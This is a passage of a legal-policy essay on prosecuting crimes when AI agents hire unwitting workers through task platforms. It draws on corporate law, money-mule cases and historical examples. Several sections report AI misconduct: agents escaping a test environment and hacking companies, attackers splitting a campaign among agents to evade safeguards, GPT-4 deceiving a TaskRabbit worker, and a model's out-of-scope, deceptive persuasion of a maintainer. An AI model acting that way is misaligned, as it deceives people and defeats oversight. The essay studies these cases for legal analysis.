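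The collective knowledge doctrine combines what a company's employees and other human agents know, so for now it does not cover information held only by an AI agent. A court could extend it to software by treating the agent's files as company records, which managers are expected to know. Even then, the doctrine would establish only knowledge. The law firm Coblentz notes that specific intent was a separate element in the Bank of New England case. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that courts have generally refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge to establish a company's intent, and that the US Department of Justice seems to be moving away from that theory. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law review article, reports that most federal circuits accept collective knowledge but courts rarely apply it. The doctrine also would not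 help prosecute a stalker acting alone, who has no employees whose knowledge a court could combine.

### Intention in a company's systems

An Australian case offers a way to find a company's intention without identifying a guilty manager. Captain Cook College earned government money for every student still enrolled on a certain date, and the students took on debts for their courses. Recruiters working on commission signed people up with free laptops and misleading claims. At first the college checked that students understood the debt and could do the course, and about half withdrew before that date. It then removed the checks, and its income from the scheme rose from A$326,125 in August 2015 to about A$18.9 million in December, according to Bant's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024).

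In the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), all seven judges agreed that Productivity Partners, a college, had behaved unconscionably. Justice Gordon reasoned that corporations "think" and act through systems, and Justice Edelman took a similar approach. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, reads two more judges as supporting Gordon's reasoning. The college knew what its checks were for, so removing them was evidence that it meant to profit from people who should not have enrolled.

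Elise Bant, a law professor whose work both judges cited, calls this model systems intentionality. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, uses the example of a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe means to bake a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing. If pancakes come out instead, the cook may claim a mistake but has to prove it, and the claim becomes hard to believe if the cook uses the same recipe repeatedly. Suppose a debt-collection company's agent posts strangers outside one debtor's home. That may be a malfunction. But if the agent is still doing this by the tenth debtor, with complaints on file and the settings unchanged, the company means it to happen.

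The model is therefore more useful against a business than against somebody who uses an agent once. It also fits some software better than others. Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, applies it to Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts. People designed that scheme and kept it running, so its operation is good evidence of what they wanted. If an AI agent invents its own method, that method is weaker evidence of what the company wanted. The company still chose to give the agent money and let it hire people without approval, but that choice looks more like recklessness than intention. The Australian case was also about civil penalties under consumer law, and a criminal court might want stronger proof.

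### Failure to prevent

In the UK, a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud by someone acting for it, even if no manager knew. The fraud offence, the newest of these, is in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 and applies to large organisations. Prosecutors must prove that an associated person committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

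Section 199 would not cover an agent that committed a fraud through unwitting workers, because the agent is not a person and the workers did not commit fraud if they did not know about it. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a version of the offence that does not need a human offender. Prosecutors would prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

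Slabe wrote after agents powered by OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other firm. An independent investigation found that about 700 agents took part. Slabe argues that no criminal offence squarely fitted what happened, although a human who did the same would have committed several. The agents hired nobody, but agents that did hire people would raise the same difficulty.

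A rival proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat a company's AI as its employee. American companies are already criminally liable for what employees do within their jobs and partly for the company's benefit. Slabe objects that the proposal would make the quality of a company's safeguards irrelevant to its guilt, and that a court would still have to find a state of mind. The failure-to-prevent offence avoids both problems because guilt depends on what the company did beforehand.

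Slabe's offence also puts the burden of proof on AI companies, which have test results and logs to use as evidence. Singapore requires some money mules to prove that they had no reason to suspect anything, even though a mule may have no records to offer. But Slabe's offence is aimed at companies that both develop and deploy a system, so it would not cover the creditor who rents someone else's agent, and a few frightening nights for one debtor might not meet the harm threshold. A legislature could extend the offence to any business that gives an agent the power to hire. Reasonable precautions might then include a spending limit and human approval of each hire. Krook doubts that humans can review the hundreds of decisions an agent makes, but usually only a small share of those decisions are hires.

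### Judging agents by what they do

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, that people should not escape liability by using software that cannot intend anything. They would hold AI agents to objective standards. A court could presume that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require reasonable care. The people and organisations that use the agent would be liable if it failed to meet the standard.

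Gervais and Nay (2026) take a similar approach to intention itself in *The Phantom Agent*, writing that it "has never been a simple report on inner mental states". Courts routinely infer intention from conduct, but the jury that inferred what Jewell thought about the car was drawing a conclusion about a human's actual thoughts. If a court attributed an agent's presumed intention to the creditor, it would convict the creditor on the basis of an intention that no human had. Ayres and Balkin's standards are easier to defend for compensation and regulatory fines than for a charge of stalking.

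Mukherjee and Chang avoid this difficulty by treating the agent's behaviour as evidence about the humans around it. Under their proposal, Operational Agency, a court would examine three features of the system after the harm: its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intention, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the care someone should have taken. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved and trace how each contributed.

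For the debtor's letter, the logs might show that the agent chose nightly visits because it predicted they would frighten the debtor into paying. They might also show that the agent had asked for permission to hire people and that the creditor had turned such requests off. Only the second finding bears much on the creditor's guilt, because the creditor may never have read the agent's prediction. The five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, where liability often does not depend on a guilty mind. In a prosecution, the method could help to show who made which choice, but prosecutors would still have to prove what that person knew.

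### Why general awareness does not convict a platform

A hiring platform is easier to find than most deployers, and its managers surely know that some clients have bad intentions. Under American criminal law, that knowledge is not enough to convict the platform of helping with a crime. Prosecutors must usually show that it meant to help. Two prosecutions illustrate the difference between knowing and intending.

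Backpage was a classified advertising site that the Department of Justice seized in 2018, calling it the internet's leading forum for prostitution advertisements. Its staff removed explicit wording from advertisements before publishing them, and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty. In 2023 a jury convicted three other officers, one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, only of money laundering.

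FedEx delivered drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. According to the 2014 indictment, officials had warned the company several times, and it kept shipping after it learned that some of the pharmacies' owners had been arrested. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop.

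Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how detailed the help was, whether it was useful mainly to criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as everyone else. The case against it was dropped, perhaps because of weak evidence, and sets no precedent, but the Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. The Court held that aiding and abetting required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and that the companies' general awareness was not enough. That was a civil case, and a criminal court is unlikely to require less.

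A task platform that lists errands and holds payments for everyone is in FedEx's position. It would be closer to Backpage's if its staff changed "follow her home" to "record a pedestrian's route" so that the listing passed moderation. If the platform's software made that change without an employee asking for it, prosecutors would again have to look for human intent. A platform would be at much greater risk if its staff learned that a particular client was stalking someone and arranged the next errand anyway, especially in England, where a person who knowingly helps with a crime can be guilty without wanting it to happen.

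### Duties that need no guilty mind

Regulators could instead give platforms and deployers duties that are simple to check. A platform that failed to keep a record would be fined for that failure, whether or not it knew about the stalking. Slabe opposes strict liability for serious crimes but accepts it for breaches such as missing a reporting deadline. The US Supreme Court has largely confined strict liability to regulatory offences of that kind with modest penalties.

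One such duty is to say when the client is software. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. California's older bot law is narrower because it applies only to someone who intends to mislead, which again requires proof of intent. Disclosure would make labels like RentAHuman's "human" more reliable, and it would be easy to prove that a label was false, but workers would still not learn from it what an errand was for.

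Records that link tasks would matter more to investigators. If a platform gave every agent an identifier tied to its client and kept the listings, messages and reports, the three stalking errands would appear together under one account. Krook's objection to punishing agents, that a user can start a new one, is weaker if the identifier identifies a person whom a court can punish. Because the records would show who had been watching whom, platforms would need to restrict access.

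The link to a person depends on verifying who pays. The INFORM Consumers Act, an American law, already requires online marketplaces to collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of high-volume sellers. A task platform would have to check its buyers instead, and could do so while holding the money in escrow. A volume threshold would exempt small clients like David, with his Pepsi errand, but also a stalker who needed only three errands. The check would therefore have to cover small clients too, at least when an errand involved watching a private person.

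The main proposals that Slabe discusses would not create these duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits from companies that build advanced AI. Slabe also cites an analysis finding that new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Better reporting about developers could reveal that a model tends to recruit people for harmful plans, but it would not show the police who had paid for an errand.

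### When nobody above the worker can be reached

Most of these routes require an identifiable defendant, but a deployer can hide behind a front company or pay somebody for the use of a verified account, in which case the records lead to another worker who may know very little. Freely downloadable models add to the difficulty because they leave no logs on the developer's servers and users can remove their safeguards. A developer could still be liable for careless testing before release, but it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The agent must still find and pay workers, so the platform's duties remain useful even when the developer has lost control of the model.

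Spreading the errands over several platforms makes those duties less effective. If three platforms each receive one errand from a stalking plan, each platform's records show only an ordinary task. A verified identity would help the police connect the errands after a complaint, but preventing the harm would require the platforms to share information about clients or the people being watched. That would be a large intrusion into privacy to prevent a rare crime.

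An agent may also act on nobody's behalf. Krook describes agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets and quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares abandoned agents to "space junk". What such an agent does years later can't be attributed to a deployer's recklessness, and there may be no company whose systems a court could examine. Platforms could be required to bar any agent from hiring unless a verified person accepts responsibility for it. That would keep abandoned agents off platforms that complied, but a platform abroad could ignore the rule and still accept their payments.

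## Whether ordinary-looking tasks can really hide a criminal purpose

Krook's argument is strongest if a worker can do a criminal errand without noticing anything wrong with it, but if such errands usually contain red flags, the argument from willful blindness is stronger. The listings on RentAHuman offer some evidence of which is closer to the truth. Older evidence comes from cases in which murderers, smugglers and at least one government employed people who said they did not know what their work was for.

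### The listings on RentAHuman

Mehta and Deshkumar had two coders separately judge whether each of 303 listings from February 2026 was "security-relevant", meaning roughly that it could serve some kind of abuse. The coders disagreed about 24 listings and discussed them, counting a listing as harmless if they still could not agree. Mehta and Deshkumar report a kappa of 0.86 for the coders' agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That figure is too high for 24 disagreements. If each coder flagged around a sixth of the listings, kappa would be about 0.7, which is still reasonable agreement on a question that calls for judgment.

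The coders then sorted the abusive listings into six classes.

| Class | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk for somebody else |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as another person in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
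| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with 500 places on offer |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assistance with one-time passwords |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The median price across all the listings, excluding two jokes priced at around a million dollars, was $25 per worker. The abstract wrongly gives this as the median price of abuse. In four of the six classes, the median was $13 or less. Clients posted 32.7% of the listings through software channels, and the site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303.

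Most of the listings outside the reconnaissance class asked for something that a worker could see was improper. A worker can tell that attending job interviews as someone else is dishonest without knowing the client's plans, and that listing also demanded "discretion and confidentiality at all times". Like the worker who lies to a bank for a car loan, these workers know enough about their own part to be at fault. Listings with such warning signs still attracted applicants. One for bulk email accounts received 87 applications, and the request for help with login codes received 79.

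Seven of the twelve reconnaissance listings came from an automated system that asked people to phone an organisation and send the answer to a web address. Another was David's Pepsi errand, which both coders independently marked as security-relevant. A reasonable person would suspect nothing if asked when a library opens, and there is no evidence that the calls did any harm. The researchers were concerned that software was collecting the answers, apparently without human review. This class is therefore the most relevant to task fragmentation, but its count of abuse is the least reliable.

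One reconnaissance listing resembled the stalking example. It asked a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person, and it required skill in open-source intelligence (finding information in public sources). But the client had not divided the job, so a single worker would have known who the target was and that somebody wanted a stranger to track them down. None of the three workers in the stalking example knew that much.

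### What the screening rules can detect

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple software could have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules that look for signs such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, contact outside the platform, and large numbers of openings at low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and all but one of the flagged listings were abusive.

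This result mostly shows that the researchers could describe listings they had already read, because they wrote the rules after labelling the listings and then tested them on the same ones. They present this order as a safeguard that kept the rules from influencing the labels, but it allowed the labels to influence the rules. The rules also affected some labels, since the researchers re-examined two borderline listings that the rules had flagged and then counted them as abusive. In addition, they did not count obvious spam and test posts as false positives. A fair test would need listings that nobody had seen when writing the rules.

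The study's two counts of abusive listings do not match, and it does not explain the difference. The six classes add up to 35 listings, and perhaps only 33 different ones, because the coders put two listings in two classes each. The results for the rules include 51 abusive listings, though every abusive listing was supposed to have a class. The rule about many places at low pay accounts for 34 of the 51, so some listings may have counted as abusive in one part of the study and not in the other. Depending on which total is right, between 11% and 17% of the listings were abusive. Both figures are lower than the roughly 30% that earlier research cited in the study found on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for hiring freelancers.

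None of the seven rules would obviously flag the three stalking errands. Each needs one worker, stays on the platform and involves no account or password. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a sophisticated poster could get round the rules, and describe them as a minimum. A more basic limit is that the two coders would also have seen a well-hidden criminal errand as harmless and put it among the 250 or so ordinary listings. The study is good evidence that crude abuse is common and easy to see, but it can't measure how much careful concealment there was.

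Two other findings suggest that workers would find it hard to connect related errands. One account posted 20 listings under three different names, one of them "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Someone browsing the site would have had no reason to think they came from one client. Another account, called "Cursor Agent" on some of its posts, listed seven pieces of software and design work, apparently because a programmer's AI assistant was passing on parts of its job. This is task fragmentation, though probably innocent. If agents routinely divide their work like this, a worker who notices that a job is part of something larger learns very little about whether the larger plan is criminal.

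The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers, who earned nothing on the site, accepted one errand that had a hidden purpose. The listing offered $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic and looked ordinary, but he then found that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI startup, according to Futurism. He felt "hoodwinked" and ignored the next message. He learned the purpose in time to drop out. A publicity stunt only works if people eventually hear about it, so this client had little reason to keep the secret for long, whereas a stalker would have good reason to keep it.

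### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX, a banned nerve agent, on the face of Kim Jong-nam at an airport in Kuala Lumpur. Kim, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died within two hours. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they had thought it was a prank for a hidden-camera television show. Malaysian prosecutors charged both with murder, which carried a mandatory death sentence. They also accused four North Korean men, who had left the country on the morning of the attack. According to Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018), prosecutors argued that these men had recruited and trained the women and supplied the poison. The women knew them only by code names.

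The planners hardly fragmented the task. The women carried out the attack themselves, in front of security cameras, so if they were innocent, it was because they believed the cover story and didn't know what was on their hands. Their lawyers said that the men had previously paid them to play similar pranks on strangers. If so, the women had good reason to expect that this one would be harmless too.

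At the end of the prosecution's case, Judge Azmi Ariffin was not persuaded by the prank story and ordered the women to present a defence. Under Malaysian law, this meant the evidence would justify a conviction if they did not answer it. He inferred from their actions that they intended to kill, since they had aimed for the eyes, where the poison would enter the body faster, and then hurried to separate washrooms. On the security footage they seemed tense before washing their hands and relaxed afterwards. He also found it significant that the washrooms were on different levels, according to Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018), and concluded that the women were afraid of being caught.

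Some of this evidence is weaker than the judge suggested. A person who has just wiped an unpleasant liquid on a stranger's face as a joke would probably be nervous, leave quickly and want to wash. The women's hurry to the washrooms would be much stronger evidence if they had been told the liquid was dangerous, but that was the point in dispute. The judge said it was for the women to explain their conduct.

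In March 2019, prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah, whose government had lobbied for her release, and she walked free. The South China Morning Post's *Kim Jong-nam murder trial* reports that the authorities refused to do the same for Huong. The following month they offered her a lesser charge of "voluntarily causing hurt by dangerous weapons or means", which had a maximum sentence of ten years, according to UPI (2019). Huong pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest. DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) noted that, with the time she had already served, she was due for release that May.

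No court therefore decided whether either woman believed the story. The outcomes are poor evidence of what they believed, because the two women did much the same thing and gave the same explanation but were treated differently, possibly for diplomatic reasons. The case does show that even someone who performs the fatal act can have an arguable claim to have believed a cover story, and that a judge may readily infer knowledge from closeness to the harm. A judge would have much less basis for inferring the knowledge of a worker who wrote down when somebody left a building weeks before an attack.

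### Drug couriers and *Diaz v. United States*

Some drug couriers don't know they are carrying drugs. Singapore's prosecutors accepted that Adili didn't know about the methamphetamine in the lining of his suitcase. In 2011 Mexican soldiers found marijuana in the car of Ana Isela Martinez, a teacher who commuted from Ciudad Juárez to El Paso, and she spent several weeks in jail. American investigators were by then looking into smugglers who hid drugs in the cars of regular commuters, without asking them to run any errand, and retrieved the drugs on the other side of the border.

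Job advertisements are a closer comparison. In 2012 US immigration officials bought space in Tijuana newspapers to warn readers that traffickers were advertising jobs that involved driving across the border. They had linked dozens of arrests to such advertisements. Someone who answered one could believe they were driving a company car for an ordinary employer. Some of those arrested may have guessed the truth or invented the job afterwards, so we can't tell from the arrests how many were deceived. But officials thought the deception was common enough to warn the public.

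Prosecutors often argue that unwitting participants are rare. In 2020 border officers stopped Delilah Diaz as she drove into California and found more than 54 pounds of methamphetamine in the car's door panels. She said the car was her boyfriend's and she knew nothing about the drugs. Prosecutors had to prove that she knew. At her trial a federal agent, testifying as an expert, said that most drivers know they are carrying drugs, because traffickers generally don't trust large loads to people who don't know about them. Under cross-examination he accepted that traffickers sometimes do. The jury convicted her.

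Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars an expert witness from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the agent had not broken this rule, because he testified about what most couriers know and left the jury to decide whether Diaz was like most couriers. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought this distinction let prosecutors do indirectly what the rule forbids, since the only reason to tell a jury what most couriers know is to suggest what Diaz knew.

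The agent's reasoning does not carry over well to small errands. A trafficker has a strong motive to choose an informed driver because the load is valuable and a driver who knows nothing might leave the car somewhere or take it to a mechanic. A planner who needs one photograph of a building has nothing valuable at stake. If the worker fails to turn up, another applicant can take the picture the next day. A worker who knows the purpose might go to the police, so the worker's ignorance is usually an advantage to the planner.

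The figures would also support the opposite conclusion. If most listings on a platform are innocent, then most people who take photographs or note down times for strangers know of no crime because there is none. The share of workers on criminal errands who knew the purpose would be a more useful figure, but nobody has measured it. Defendants can use the ruling too, as Justice Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion. A worker's lawyer could call an expert to testify that people who do odd jobs for agents rarely learn why the client wants the work done.

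### Compartmentalised work at Oak Ridge

The largest example of people working without knowing the purpose of their work was a lawful project. During the Second World War, the US government built a town at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to produce uranium for the first atomic bombs. About 75,000 people lived there at its peak, and most learned what they had been making when the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. *Life* magazine estimated that month that a few dozen people in the country had understood the full meaning of the project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms.

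At one of the plants, young women, many of them just out of school, sat at control panels and adjusted knobs to keep needles within a given range. They were operating the machines that separated the uranium, but their supervisors did not tell them so. Not knowing the purpose did not make them worse at the work. Kenneth Nichols, an army officer who helped run the project, noticed that they were producing more than the scientists who had developed the machines. The physicist Ernest Lawrence agreed to a contest between the two groups, and the scientists lost. Nichols believed this was because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small changes in the readings, whereas the operators simply corrected them.

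This supports Krook on one point. Dividing a project can hide its purpose from tens of thousands of people for two years, even when they live together and can compare what they know. Workers hired for separate errands usually can't compare what they know, much as a workshop that makes one component of a split industrial order may never meet the firms that make the others.

But Oak Ridge is weaker evidence that people would overlook a crime. The workers could see that they were part of something secret. There were fences, guards and billboards telling them to keep quiet, and people who asked too many questions risked losing their jobs. In peacetime, a private employer who behaved like this would arouse suspicion immediately. Everyone at Oak Ridge already had a satisfactory and true explanation, which was that they were doing war work. A criminal planner has to invent an explanation that stays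 believable whatever the worker sees during the errand.

Secrecy at Oak Ridge also failed against George Koval, a Soviet spy who could see several parts of the work because his job checking radiation levels took him into many of the buildings. A worker in a fragmented plan could similarly learn more by accepting two or three of the errands. Someone who notes when the target leaves in the morning might also take the job of recording the car at night, and would then know far more than a worker who did only one of them.

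Some errands are suspicious however carefully a planner divides the rest. Krook's terrorist example includes finding the location of a major sporting event, which anyone can look up, and buying fertilizer. Krook describes every task as innocuous, but British law requires sellers to report suspicious purchases of some fertilizers, so a stranger's request to buy one and hand it over might well trouble a reasonable person. A plan that needs only photographs and departure times is easier to hide than one that needs something dangerous or tightly controlled, so the stalking example illustrates complete ignorance better than the terrorist attack does.

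### When the agent misses the context

The AI agent may not see the whole plan either. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, describes a hacking group that divided a real campaign among several AI agents to get past their safeguards. A deployer who wanted to stalk someone could similarly ask an agent for one errand at a time without revealing the purpose, leaving the agent no better informed than the people it hired.

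Experiments suggest that agents often do not react to warning signs that the user's instructions don't mention. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), researchers gave harmless-sounding instructions to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In one case, the agent was on a website that sold weapons. It sorted the machine guns by price, put the most expensive one, at $11,995, in the shopping cart, and continued to the checkout page, where it noted that it should not enter payment details. In another, the agent accepted a software agreement and installed the program without reading the agreement's harmful terms.

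A human who behaved as either agent did would be more like the careless worker than the unsuspecting one, because the weapons were on the screen and the terms were available to read. The first agent also stopped before paying, so the test shows that it would start a purchase but not that it would complete one.

Tests in business settings produced similar results. In May 2026 researchers released LARA, a set of tests that puts an agent in a simulated company with access to email, customer records and a telephone. The agent's instructions would usually be lawful, but in the circumstances of each test, following them would break European law on AI or data protection. A panel of AI judges decided whether the agent had broken the law. Telling agents to obey the rules did not reliably make them do so, as the title of *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* indicates.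 An agent that overlooks the illegality of its own task is unlikely to warn a worker about it.

If the agent never learned the purpose, its logs will not contain it. A prosecutor who obtained them would find three unremarkable requests, and would have to prove what the deployer wanted from other evidence, such as a history of threats against the target. The deployer would still be guilty under the doctrine of innocent agency, but the agent's ignorance would make the case harder to prove.

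### Whether an agent must plan the deception

One reader of Krook's argument objected online that, to recruit unwitting helpers, an agent would first have to work out what they must not find out, and why. Current agents usually do much of their reasoning in written text, so if the objection is right, an agent that set out to deceive its workers would tend to leave a record of that intention, which its developer could detect or a court could later read. GPT-4 left such a record in the TaskRabbit test.

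That is a good reason to keep and monitor agents' reasoning, but it does not make such plans unlikely. An agent can reason about deception and then carry it out, as GPT-4 did. More recent models have deceived people without being told to. According to Scientific American, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 actions outside the intended scope of a test, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious episode, the agent tried to persuade a real person who maintained a software project to accept its code, through sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm. Unusual network traffic had alerted the institute.

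The objection also overlooks that workers often stay ignorant without anyone trying to keep them so. The agent that stationed strangers outside a debtor's home could have given only an address, a time and a fee in each listing because the worker needed nothing else. Its reasoning would then contain nothing about deception. A RentAHuman listing omits the purpose unless someone adds it, so workers can stay ignorant without the guards and censors that Oak Ridge had to employ to keep its workers from learning too much.

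Another reader doubted that anyone could commit much crime without some of the hired people knowing, and pointed out that human criminals could already hire unwitting helpers this way but rarely cause serious trouble by doing so. The older cases partly support this, because the unwitting helpers usually had someone nearby who knew the plan. The smugglers had to load the commuters' cars and later recover the drugs. The four North Korean men were at the airport during the attack, and the judge in Kuala Lumpur treated them as part of the chain that led to Kim's death, although they never touched him.

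An AI agent could take over some of this supervision by checking photographs and sending a replacement when a worker failed to appear. It could not load a car or stand in a departure hall, so at least one human would still have to understand any plan that needed informed supervision on the spot. Plans that only gather information, like the stalker's, don't need such a person.

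## What money-mule cases show about proving knowledge

Fraudsters already recruit thousands of strangers to perform one step of a crime, moving the money, and courts have had to decide what those strangers knew. A scammer who persuades somebody in another country to pay needs a money mule to receive the payment, in an account or in person, and pass it on. Many mules never meet the person who instructs them, which makes them the closest existing equivalent to workers hired by an AI agent.

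### How people become mules

Many mules start as victims of a romance or lottery scam, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules*, a press release about a 2024 campaign. The scammer wins their trust, then asks them to receive some money and pass it on. Others apply for what they think is a real work-from-home job. Some people rent out their bank accounts, like the man in Teo's example who took S$800 from a stranger and said he had suspected nothing. People who are paid for doing nothing have more reason to question the stranger's purpose than people who believe they are helping a partner or doing a job.

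A courier's account of the job can contain very little detail. The Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026) reports that Latvian police detained a courier born in 1959 in October 2026. Police said a criminal group had hired him to collect cash from fraud victims and deliver it to addresses he received by phone or messaging app. The man said a foreign company had offered him the job and that he had never met his employer. He may have been lying, but an AI agent could hire a courier in this way.

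Couriers may also become more common. *FBI Warns Courier Cash Pickups Are Driving Crypto Scams* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a June 2026 FBI warning that cryptocurrency scammers were using couriers to get around bank transfers. A courier who carries cash doesn't create bank statements, which are some of the best evidence prosecutors have in mule cases.

### What American prosecutors must prove

To convict someone of concealment laundering under 18 U.S.C. § 1956, the main federal laundering statute, prosecutors must prove that the money came from one of the crimes the statute lists, such as drug dealing. They must also prove the defendant knew that the money came from some form of unlawful activity and that the transaction was designed at least partly to hide its source, ownership or control.

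Section 1956 requires the defendant to know only that the money came from "some form, though not necessarily which form" of activity that is a felony under state, federal or foreign law. A mule who thinks they are moving drug money is therefore guilty even if it came from a romance scam. The English rule in *Bainbridge* protects a helper who suspects only some unspecified crime, but section 1956 gives no such protection to a mule who is sure the money is criminal without knowing which crime produced it.

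Knowledge is still necessary, so slight suspicion or carelessness is not enough. In the four cases that follow, all the defendants were charged with conspiracy, so prosecutors also had to prove that each one had joined an agreement to launder money.

### Guilty of the laundering but not of the fraud

Between 2011 and 2015, a group of fraudsters formed relationships with people on dating sites, then asked them for money to cover invented hospital bills, plane tickets and business troubles. Olusola Olla and others opened "drop accounts" that received millions of dollars from the victims, according to the Justice Department's *Greensboro, North Carolina Co-Conspirator Convicted of Defrauding Victims of Millions of Dollars* (2017). Olla and the others then moved the money through transfers and cheques, and arranged many cash transactions to avoid the reports required for amounts over $10,000.

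The jury acquitted Olla of conspiring to commit the fraud, a romance scam, and of conspiring to launder money to promote it. It convicted him of conspiring to conceal the proceeds and of structuring, and he received 48 months in prison. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors had not proved he knew about the scam. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *United States v. Olla* (2018) that they only had to prove he knew the money came from something illegal.

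The short opinion does not set out the evidence of what Olla suspected. The structuring conviction is some indication that he suspected something, since that crime requires intent to evade the bank reports. The trial judge had also told jurors to consider whether Olla had deliberately ignored something that would otherwise have been obvious to him. Olla objected that he had taken no step to avoid the truth and had at most failed to ask questions.

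The Fourth Circuit held that failing to investigate can be a deliberate action to avoid learning the facts. That holding would help a prosecutor against the worker outside the building who suspects stalking and keeps quiet. But the opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. This part also made no difference to the result, because the court had already said it could uphold the conviction on the evidence that Olla actually knew.

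### When the same evidence fits knowledge and blindness

Sandra Wert-Ruiz was a professional, unlike most mules. She ran a cheque-cashing and money-transfer business in New Jersey that sent $13 million through Western Union in 1994. Angel Rayo, whose similar business was laundering drug money, asked her to be its agent. Couriers brought her cash, often in gym bags, and she and her employees handwrote thousands of receipts for transfers to people in the Dominican Republic. Investigators looked for the people named on more than a hundred of the receipts and found none.

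At her trial, Wert-Ruiz said she had copied the receipts from what appeared to be real ones and had not known about the laundering. There was plenty of evidence that she had at least been suspicious. She knew that the others called money "tarjetas", Spanish for cards, and dropped zeros when they discussed amounts. A customs agent testified that Wert-Ruiz had admitted finding the volume of cash suspicious. When he asked whether it came from drugs, she mentioned her education and asked "where else would money come from in that amount". Rayo testified that she never asked him where the money came from, and that he had not asked either because "I did not want to know."

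The judge's instruction used the Model Penal Code's high-probability test. It also required proof that Wert-Ruiz deliberately tried to avoid learning both that the money came from crime and that the transactions were meant to disguise it, so carelessness was not enough. The jury convicted her, and she received six years in prison.

In her appeal, the Third Circuit's *United States v. Wert-Ruiz* (2000), she argued that the judge should not have let the jury consider willful blindness. She conceded that prosecutors had enough evidence to show that she knew. But she said that if jurors believed that evidence, she was a knowing participant, and if they did not, she was innocent. None of it, she argued, suggested that she had suspected the truth and avoided confirming it.

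The Third Circuit disagreed because jurors may believe part of what a witness says. They could have believed that she was knowingly creating a false paper trail but never learned its purpose because she took care not to ask. This reasoning is logically sound, and Rayo's account of himself shows that some people do behave that way. But it lets prosecutors ask for a willful-blindness instruction in many cases where they are really trying to prove actual knowledge, which gives jurors a second way to convict if that proof fails.

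Wert-Ruiz also argued that a person cannot be blind to a conspiracy and still agree to join it. The Second Circuit had used similar reasoning to limit the doctrine, but the Third Circuit rejected the argument, citing its own earlier decision. This disagreement between the circuits could matter to workers who are given fragments of a larger task, since they may not know that anyone else is involved.

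### A company run on a boyfriend's instructions

The First Circuit's *United States v. Sepetu* (2026) concerned someone much closer to an ordinary worker. Maryann Schirmer met a man calling himself Shawn Walker on a dating website and sent more than $3 million to accounts he named. "Walker" was Samuel Ansah. Nafis Quaye, who claimed to export cars and computers, described Ansah as his buyer in Ghana. Over six years, Quaye had friends and relatives register companies and open bank accounts for him.

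One of them was his girlfriend, Sunna Sepetu. She registered a company called Logitech, opened three accounts for it, wired money wherever Quaye told her to and sent him screenshots as proof. She knew neither Schirmer nor Ansah. The only direct evidence connecting either defendant to the romance scam was one email to an account belonging to another of Quaye's companies. Both testified that they had not known the money came from crime.

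The jury convicted them on circumstantial evidence. Against Sepetu it included the following:

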